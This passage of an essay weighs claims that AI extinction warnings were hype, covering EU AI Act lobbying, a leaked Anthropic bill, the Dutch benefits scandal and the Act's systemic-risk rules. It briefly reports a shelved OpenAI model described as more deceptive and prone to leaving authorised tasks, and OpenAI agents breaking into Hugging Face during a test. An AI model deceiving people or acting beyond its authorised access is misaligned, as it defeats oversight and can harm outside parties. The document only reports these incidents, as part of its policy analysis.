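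This is a fair criticism of a company that blames "the algorithm" for its own choices. It fits the pause letter less well, because the signatories asked for independent audits and for liability when AI causes harm, and both would make it harder for companies to avoid responsibility. Alombert agrees that AI is dangerous, but she thinks the danger comes from automating human expression under the control of a few private companies, not from the arrival of a digital mind.

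O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities in Cork, made perhaps the most complete version of the charge in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* in December 2025. He calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He argues that by warning of catastrophe, executives such as Altman make themselves seem indispensable, justify enormous investment and avoid democratic oversight. He dismisses Anthropic's emphasis on safety as theatre.

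### Does fear sell AI?

Talk of extinction could work as advertising, even though few companies would tell customers that their product might kill them, because AI companies warn mostly about future systems. Investors can take such a warning as a promise of enormous power, while customers go on using today's chatbots without alarm. O'Sullivan suggests that normal business measures may seem irrelevant to a company building "humanity's last invention", which would help to explain why investors value AI companies so highly before they have shown a steady profit.

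However, many of the people who gave the warning had no AI to sell. Good published his argument in 1965, and Bostrom was a philosopher at a university. Even Altman gave the warning about ten months before he helped found OpenAI, writing on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

Hinton is an even clearer case. He left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He was 75, so he gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have, but his warnings did not help him sell AI. Bengio signed both statements of 2023 as a university professor. Attention to the risk now helps him raise money for his non-profit, which works on safer AI, but he did not found it until 2025.

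These cases show that the warnings were not just advertising. Companies may still have used them as advertising, since a company can profit from someone else's sincere warning. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings increased investment. Meta's leaders also did not sign, so not all of the industry wanted this kind of publicity.

### Lobbying in Brussels

There is much better evidence that AI companies tried to shape regulation in their favour. In May 2023 Altman told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems, and then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, revealed that OpenAI had meanwhile been trying to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

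Perrigo's main document is a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent to European officials in September 2022. The company wrote that, by itself, "GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although people could use it in high-risk ways. It also asked officials to drop an amendment that would have applied the Act's strict rules to systems whose text or images people might mistake for human work. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted of its safety measures, but refused to have those measures made the legal minimum.

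Other companies lobbied too. *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Companies and trade associations had 84, civil society groups 12, and academics one. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of passages in the Act. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts. Companies kept up the pressure after the Act became law. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) covers a later report by the same group on how companies pushed the Commission to weaken the code meant to help them comply.

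But did talk of extinction help the companies do this? Corporate Europe Observatory thinks so. In its view, such talk gave companies access to politicians and let them make voluntary promises about the distant future while distracting from present harms. This may well be true of some meetings. However, most of the lobbying it describes used the opposite argument, that the technology was not very dangerous:

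- OpenAI argued that its general-purpose systems did not belong in the high-risk category.
- Microsoft wanted rules about "the risk of the applications and not on the technology".
- When negotiators considered outside checks on the most capable models, whose abilities "may not yet be fully understood", Google asked them to reject the idea.

Someone who feared superintelligence would have wanted those outside checks, so the documents give little support to Bryson's suggestion that the extinction statement was meant to slow or misdirect the AI Act.

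A related theory is that large companies want strict rules because small rivals cannot afford to follow them. A €10 million licence, for example, would equal nearly a tenth of the €105 million that the French start-up Mistral raised four weeks after its founding, but less than a thousandth of the $13 billion Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Altman's proposal to Congress fits this theory quite well, but the dispute in Brussels does not, because large American companies and the European start-ups' supporters both fought the rules.

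O'Sullivan objects that governments devote their political effort to speculative future systems. He cites a US executive order that placed its strongest duties on developers of the largest models, who had to give the government technical information and show that their models stayed within safety limits. Talk of catastrophe therefore did little to protect these companies from oversight, if that was its purpose.

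### Anthropic's leaked bill

The critics have a better example from October 2026, when Politico published a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in the US Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The law would also override some state laws on AI.

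Under these terms, the government could block a model only to prevent a catastrophe, so it could not block one for biased hiring, however widespread. This is close to what the critics had feared, since the company asking for the law was known for warning about catastrophe.

The draft looked weak even as protection against catastrophe. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was, and that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have won. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, answered that the draft put ideas Anthropic had already published into legal language and did not include everything it wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that a company does not ask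 Congress for its ideal law, but still thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic would offer these terms even as a starting point.

These objections came from people who take catastrophic risk seriously. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft left safety advocates "viscerally angry" and that the company agreed to revise it. So the affair is good evidence that a company will use concern about catastrophe to seek rules it can accept, but it is also evidence against treating everyone with that concern as the industry's ally.

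### Acts that cost something

Sincerity is harder to test, because nobody can observe what an executive believes. A partial test is whether people have made avoidable sacrifices.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the next month. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

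OpenAI's decision not to release the model is evidence that safety tests can stop a release there, but it is weak evidence about whether anyone at the company fears extinction. A company that cared only about sales might have released the model anyway, but it might also have withheld it, because customers don't want a deceptive model and the cost was limited, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

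O'Sullivan describes a case in which commercial interests prevailed. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and he returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's work "was never about saving humanity". The episode shows how weak OpenAI's safeguards were when they threatened its business. But a company concerned only with appearances would hardly have given a non-profit board the power to dismiss its chief executive.

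Competition between companies is one possible answer to Floridi's question about why people who believed the warning would keep building AI. Suppose five companies are racing to build a dangerous system. If one stops, it gives up its whole business, and the other four carry on. Its leaders may sincerely think that stopping would achieve little and that they would be more careful than their rivals. O'Sullivan calls this logic paranoid, and it is convenient for anyone who wants to keep building.

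But leaders who reasoned this way would have a strong motive to support strict rules that bound all five companies at once, so the lobbying is stronger evidence against the companies' sincerity than their decision to keep building. It isn't evidence against the sincerity of Hinton, Bengio or anyone else who gave the warning without lobbying to weaken the rules.

### Witnesses with something to gain

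A mechanic who tells you that your brake pads are worn will make money from replacing them. You can reasonably give the mechanic's word less weight, but you can also look at the pads. Readers can likewise examine Good's and Bostrom's arguments for themselves, regardless of who owns shares in an AI company.

A mechanic's interest in selling a repair is not evidence that the brakes are fine. Similarly, a warning that Altman would give whether or not the danger was real is no reason to lower our estimate of that danger, and neither is an expectation that comes from films.

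The same reasoning applies to companies that play the risk down. If you think there is a 10% chance that a product is dangerous, and makers call their products safe 90% of the time when they are safe and 80% of the time when they are not, the maker's assurance should lower your estimate only to about 9%. OpenAI's assurance that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system is weak evidence for this reason. So is the confidence of Yann LeCun, who dismissed the fear of extinction as ridiculous in 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. His arguments still deserve the same hearing as those of Hinton and Bengio, with whom he shared a Turing Award.

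Academics have interests too. Ethicists who study present harms compete for grants and attention with people who study extinction, and Floridi advised Google. These interests do not prove Floridi wrong about superintelligence, any more than Musk's company proves Musk wrong.

### Was AI itself overhyped?

Critics also applied the word "hype" to AI itself, meaning that its abilities or value fell short of the claims made for it. In a paper submitted in November 2023, Markelius and colleagues at Cambridge called the current wave of AI hype historically unmatched in magnitude. The charge that AI is overhyped is separate from the charges about extinction, since a technology can be both overvalued and dangerous.

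Floridi made the financial version of the charge in 2024. *Why the AI Hype is another Tech Bubble* compared the AI boom with five earlier ones, including the dot-com boom of the 1990s and cryptocurrency. He argued that in all of them a potentially disruptive technology had attracted speculation that ran ahead of reality, investors had adopted new ways of valuing companies, many members of the public had invested, and regulation was inadequate. According to PPC Land, he wrote that OpenAI had reportedly spent $8.5 billion on training and staff by July 2024 and might lose $5 billion, yet investors valued it at more than $100 billion.

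In 2024, Floridi expected the bubble to burst, perhaps bringing a new "AI winter", a period when money and interest leave the field. He had already called another winter predictable in 2020, shortly before the biggest boom in AI's history. Duarte (2024), in *As the AI Bubble Deflates*, also thought the bubble might be starting to burst, citing disappointing adoption and falling share prices. Duarte runs We and AI, a British non-profit that promotes public understanding of AI.

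No AI winter had come by December 2026. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Fortune, November 2026). Customers are clearly paying for something they find useful. But the company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter and has committed to spend about $895 billion in the future. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so it will need to keep growing quickly.

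Other companies are making similar bets. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) lists 2026 spending plans for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft totaling as much as $740 billion. The four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. If demand grows more slowly than the companies expect, investors could lose a great deal.

The effect on the wider economy is harder to see. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, found that output per hour had risen by 2.1% in a year, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economist Jason Furman (November 2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Floridi anticipated this in his paper. According to DirectIndustry (2024), he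 pointed out that electricity took about thirty years to change industry and expected AI to need "many years, not months".

The charge of hype therefore has a mixed record. LSE's *Should you believe the AI hype?* (2026) introduces three researchers' argument that public talk about AI has gone beyond what its technical specifications warrant. After the mathematical results of 2026, this is hard to maintain about what the best systems can do, but it is still a reasonable claim about their effect on productivity.

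Whether AI is in a bubble does not tell us how powerful it will become. *AI's double bubble trouble*, from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, quotes Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI, who expects AI to transform the economy but also thinks that "a lot of people will lose a lot of money". Both happened with the internet. Dot-com shares collapsed after March 2000, but people went on to use the internet far more than before. A crash in AI shares would probably leave less money for research and could delay superintelligence by years, but it would not show that superintelligence is impossible.

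## What did they want Europe to worry about instead?

Few of the critics thought AI was harmless. In his 2015 essay, Floridi wrote that the problem was H.A.L., "Humanity At Large", rather than the film computer HAL. He feared that people would misuse digital technology and harm much of humanity and the whole planet. A year later, he told readers of the Financial Times that the priority was to avoid "painful and costly mistakes" in designing and using the technology.

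This is hard to disagree with, but a regulator could do little with it. Other critics were more specific about the machines and mistakes they meant.

### Machines that are too dumb

In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), Alan Bundy, a computer scientist in Edinburgh, argued that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb. He thought that people who see a program beat a Go champion assume it must be clever in other ways too, and may then trust such programs outside the narrow area where they work. A medical program, for example, might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it cannot diagnose. Bundy wanted designers to have a duty to build systems that detect when they reach their limits, warn users, and explain their reasoning.

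Bundy's best example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan to shoot down Soviet missiles with lasers in space. The system would have had only seconds to react, so no human could have checked its decisions. Bundy was one of many computer scientists who argued that it would probably respond to a false alarm and start the nuclear war it was supposed to prevent. Early-warning systems had already mistaken both a moonrise and a flock of geese for attacks, but people were there to stop any retaliation.

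Bundy says that dumb machines threaten individuals rather than humanity, but concedes that they could threaten humanity if someone gave them control of weapons of mass destruction. This puts him closer to the people who warned about extinction than his title suggests.

He also expected AI to remain a "zoo" of specialised programs, with people coordinating them and handling the difficult cases. That described Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo fairly well, but it doesn't fit language models, which can translate a letter, write software and help prove a theorem. His demand for warnings has held up much better. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented.

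Bishop was most worried about weapons that choose their own targets. The laws of war require soldiers to tell combatants from civilians, keep force proportionate and judge whether it is necessary, and he doubted machines could do any of these reliably. He quotes an example from Human Rights Watch in which a frightened mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would probably understand the scene, but a machine might see two armed people and a third running towards it. Bishop also quotes Noel Sharkey, who thought people pick up subtle cues that machines miss.

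This objection could weaken as machines get better at recognising toy guns, but the objection that a human being should have to answer for every death would be unaffected.

The rest of the agenda was bias, surveillance and concentrated power. Bareis and colleagues list the monopoly power of large technology companies, society's dependence on infrastructure those companies own, and the use of AI in policing vulnerable groups. They want people to study how institutions use AI before imagining the worst it might do.

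### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands provides the best-known European example of the harm these critics had in mind. The Dutch tax authority helps parents pay for childcare, giving them money in advance and checking their claims later. From 2013 to 2019 it used a program called the risk classification model to help choose which claims to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how this worked:

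1. The program learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications.
2. It gave new applications a score for the risk of error or fraud. One of the things it took into account was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.
3. An official checked the applications with the highest scores by hand.
4. The official received no explanation of why a score was high.

A check could have severe consequences for a parent, even though a high score was not evidence of wrongdoing. The authority often stopped payments while it investigated. Until 2019 it also demanded a whole year's benefit back over small faults. If a parent received €12,000 towards childcare that cost €14,000, but could prove paying only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000, the authority could reclaim the full €12,000. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros, and parents whom officials accused of intent or gross negligence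 could not get a normal repayment plan.

In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that using nationality in the program was unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million the following year. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee found in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed ministers, officials, the courts and parliament itself. The government resigned a month later.

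At the time, the usual estimate was that about 26,000 parents had suffered. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had placed more than 1,600 children from affected families in care, but when it compared these families with similar ones, it found no evidence that the scandal had made placement more likely.

The program was nowhere near human intelligence, so the case supports the critics' view that AI can do serious harm without being clever. But the program explains only part of what happened. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they suspected a particular childcare agency, and people chose to reclaim everything over a small mistake. Even a perfectly fair program would have sent some parents into a system that ruined them. Floridi's phrase "Humanity At Large" describes this better than any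 story about AI does.

### From AI4People to the Commission's experts

Floridi also tried to turn his concerns into policy. In *AI4People* (2018), Floridi, Cowls and colleagues reported the work of a committee of 12 experts that Floridi chaired. They collected 47 principles from six earlier documents and found that most fitted four principles of medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. They added a fifth, "explicability", which means that people should be able to understand how an AI system works and know who is responsible for it. Under this principle, a Dutch official given a risk score should have been able to find out how the system produced it.

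The committee made 20 recommendations. It wanted Europe to decide which tasks people should not delegate to AI, audit systems for unfair bias, compensate people harmed by AI, and set up an oversight agency similar to the European Medicines Agency. It also warned that fear or clumsy regulation could lead people to use AI too little.

One of the six documents came from a conference that the Future of Life Institute organised at Asilomar in California. In summarising it, Floridi and colleagues mention the threat of AI that repeatedly improves itself, and they put the phrase "Capability Caution" in a heading. But they were reporting other people's principles, and none of their own recommendations deals with this threat.

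Meanwhile, the European Commission had appointed 52 experts, including Floridi and his AI4People colleague Virginia Dignum, to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence that would write ethics guidelines. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) adopted all five AI4People principles and credited the project with proposing and justifying them. This is the clearest evidence that any of the critics influenced European policy.

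The influence is harder to trace after that. In the final guidelines of April 2019, the experts kept four principles: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They dropped a fifth, "do good". In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, lists it among the most controversial points. The experts derived seven practical requirements from the four principles, such as human oversight and protection of privacy, and published a self-assessment checklist in July 2020. Both the guidelines and the checklist were voluntary.

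### Superintelligence in a footnote

The experts argued most about long-term risks. Here is how their text changed in less than four months:

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Conscious AI, AI that makes and acts on its own moral judgements, and AGI that improves itself without supervision | None in the main text |
| Size of the risk | Probability perhaps very low, harm possibly very high | Uncertain, but with a high impact |
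| Advice | Keep these concerns in view and invest in reducing the uncertainty | Keep such concerns in view and assess them regularly |
| Disagreement | A note that the passage was "highly controversial" | A footnote recording that some people counted AGI and superintelligence among such concerns, while many others thought them unrealistic |

In the draft, the experts explained that a self-improving AGI might stop sharing human values even if its designers had carefully built them in, because nobody could be sure that its goals would survive self-improvement. Bostrom worried about nearly the opposite, that a machine would hold on to a bad goal too firmly.

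Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in Mainz, had helped write the passage. He told Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines* that these scenarios were very unlikely but that people should not ignore them. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and Dignum threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in, and that the section disappeared completely. In fact, a shorter version survived without its examples.

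Neither Floridi nor Dignum gives their side in the article. Smuha does not mention a threat, but she confirms that the dispute was serious. It caused more discussion than any other point and lasted until the final hour of the members' last meeting. By her account, most of them accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but they disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents were such risks. Every member signed the guidelines, and none used their right to add a dissenting opinion.

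Floridi argued that superintelligence deserved no attention and, if Klöver and Fanta are right, also helped keep it out of the main text of the advice the Commission received.

Metzinger's other complaint was about "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, had drawn up a list that included autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatic facial identification, and systems that hide that they are AI. Metzinger said members from industry had the term deleted. Klöver and Fanta count 26 of the 52 members as representatives of companies or their lobby groups, and only four as experts in ethics. In slides for a European Parliament event that March, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated".

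The same explanation does not fit the footnote, because Smuha writes that opinions about AGI often did not divide along the lines between industry, academia and civil society. She also points out that the experts did not make everything negotiable, since under the final text some rights are still absolute and developers should abandon a design that leaves no ethically acceptable trade-off.

Others shared Metzinger's disappointment. In February, Research Professional News (2019) reported that Christiane Woopen, who chaired an older ethics group advising the Commission, had "serious concerns" about the early work. In an article partly reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger calls the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world. Olle Häggström, who had worked with him on passages that the group did not use,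 agreed with both judgements. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, also endorsed Metzinger's charge that industry uses ethical debate to delay regulation.

Both sides of the dispute assumed that AI would stay specialised until AGI arrived, which soon proved wrong. The experts' draft said that all current AI was "domain-specific", meaning that each system did one kind of task, and that AGI seemed to belong to the very distant future. On 14 February 2019, the day of one of their meetings, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could attempt to translate, summarise and answer questions without special training for each task. The experts had prepared for specialised tools and argued about superintelligence, but had said little about systems in between.

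### Sorting AI by its use

In June 2019 the group behind these guidelines recommended that the Commission consider binding rules for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. But when the Commission published its plans in February 2020, two ethicists from the group complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts, in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background.

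In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, modelling much of it on the European Union's product-safety law. It sorted AI systems mainly by what people would use them for:

- **Banned uses** included social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places.
- **High-risk uses** included hiring, policing, border control and decisions about public benefits. Providers would have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible.
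- **Uses that people should know about** included chatbots and deepfakes, which would need a disclosure.
- **Everything else**, such as a spam filter, would face no new duties.

This was a sensible way to deal with the Dutch case. A program that helps decide who receives a benefit would count as high-risk however simple it was, and the tax authority's supplier would have had to check it for bias before anyone used it. The proposal also brought back some of Metzinger's red lines as bans, with legal force that the guidelines lacked. But it excluded military AI, so it did not cover the weapons that worried Bishop and Sharkey.

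General-purpose models fitted badly because the rules depended on the "intended purpose" that a provider specified for its system. Suppose a company offers a language model without specifying a purpose. A student uses it to write a poem, an employer to rank job applicants, and a criminal to plan a cyberattack. Only the employer's use is on the high-risk list. If the duties fall on the employer or its software supplier, they must answer for training data they have never seen. If the duties fall on the model's developer, it must prepare for every high-risk use that any customer might think of. Nobody has a duty to find out beforehand how much the model could help the criminal.

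There is no good evidence that Floridi or Dignum caused this gap. The Commission was following the logic of product safety, which assumes that a product, such as a toaster, has one purpose. A longer passage about conscious machines in voluntary guidelines would have done little to change the Commission's approach.

### Systemic risk

ChatGPT made the gap obvious. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on the developers of the models behind such products. That September, in a speech to Parliament, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction. Bareis and colleagues cite the speech as a sign that the idea of catastrophic AI was already shaping policy. The speech may have helped the rules in the final negotiations, but it cannot have prompted them, because Parliament had approved them three months earlier.

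The final Act came into force in August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

A model falls into the systemic-risk category by default if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

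training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that later passed the Turing test, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.

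Counting operations is a crude way to find dangerous models, since better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing. The Commission can therefore also designate a model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. But unlike the 2021 proposal, the threshold applies before anyone has chosen a use for the model.

In the preamble, lawmakers listed dangers that developers should consider, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. They did not mention superintelligence, but AI that trains more AI is much closer to what Metzinger wanted the experts to discuss in 2019 than to anything on Floridi's agenda.

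A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. Bareis and colleagues note that Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups working on it. If developers of the most capable models sign its safety chapter, they agree to assess four dangers in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

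### The position in December 2026

The rules took effect in stages, and then lawmakers delayed some of them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Rules | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans, such as the one on social scoring | February 2025 | In force |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including systemic risk | August 2025 | In force, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
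| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and public benefits | August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The developer of a very capable model must therefore already consider whether people might lose control of it, while the supplier of a program that scores parents for fraud has another year before the high-risk duties apply. This is nearly the opposite of what the critics wanted. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and it wanted to reduce the burden of regulation. Those reasons, rather than fear of extinction, explain the delay. Data protection law, which the Dutch regulator used against the tax authority, still applies.

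The same amendment added a ban that fits the critics' agenda well. Since 2 December 2026, Europe has prohibited AI apps that make fake nude images of people, as the Commission explained in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). These apps are a clear example of people misusing a capable tool that understands nothing.

### Was it the right agenda?

Most of the harms on the critics' list happened. The Dutch scandal is the best-documented case of unfair scoring. On surveillance, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024 for building a face-recognition database from billions of photographs collected without consent.

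The fear about weapons also looks justified. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that an Israeli military program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, some of whom said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. If the officers' account is accurate, requiring human approval did little to address Bishop's concern about telling combatants from civilians.

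Europe has done less about concentrated power. The largest American companies are spending so much on computing for AI that few others can afford to compete. The AI Act is not a competition law, so it was never likely to change this.

The agenda worked least well for dangers that come from what a model can do, regardless of its intended use. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and no customer had bought them for a high-risk purpose. A regulator with only the 2021 list of uses would have had no category for them.

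Floridi could reply that people designed the test badly, and that he had warned about serious design mistakes. This is true, but it makes his category very broad. If a company builds a superintelligence it cannot control, that will also be a serious design mistake, and Bostrom would readily blame Humanity At Large for it.
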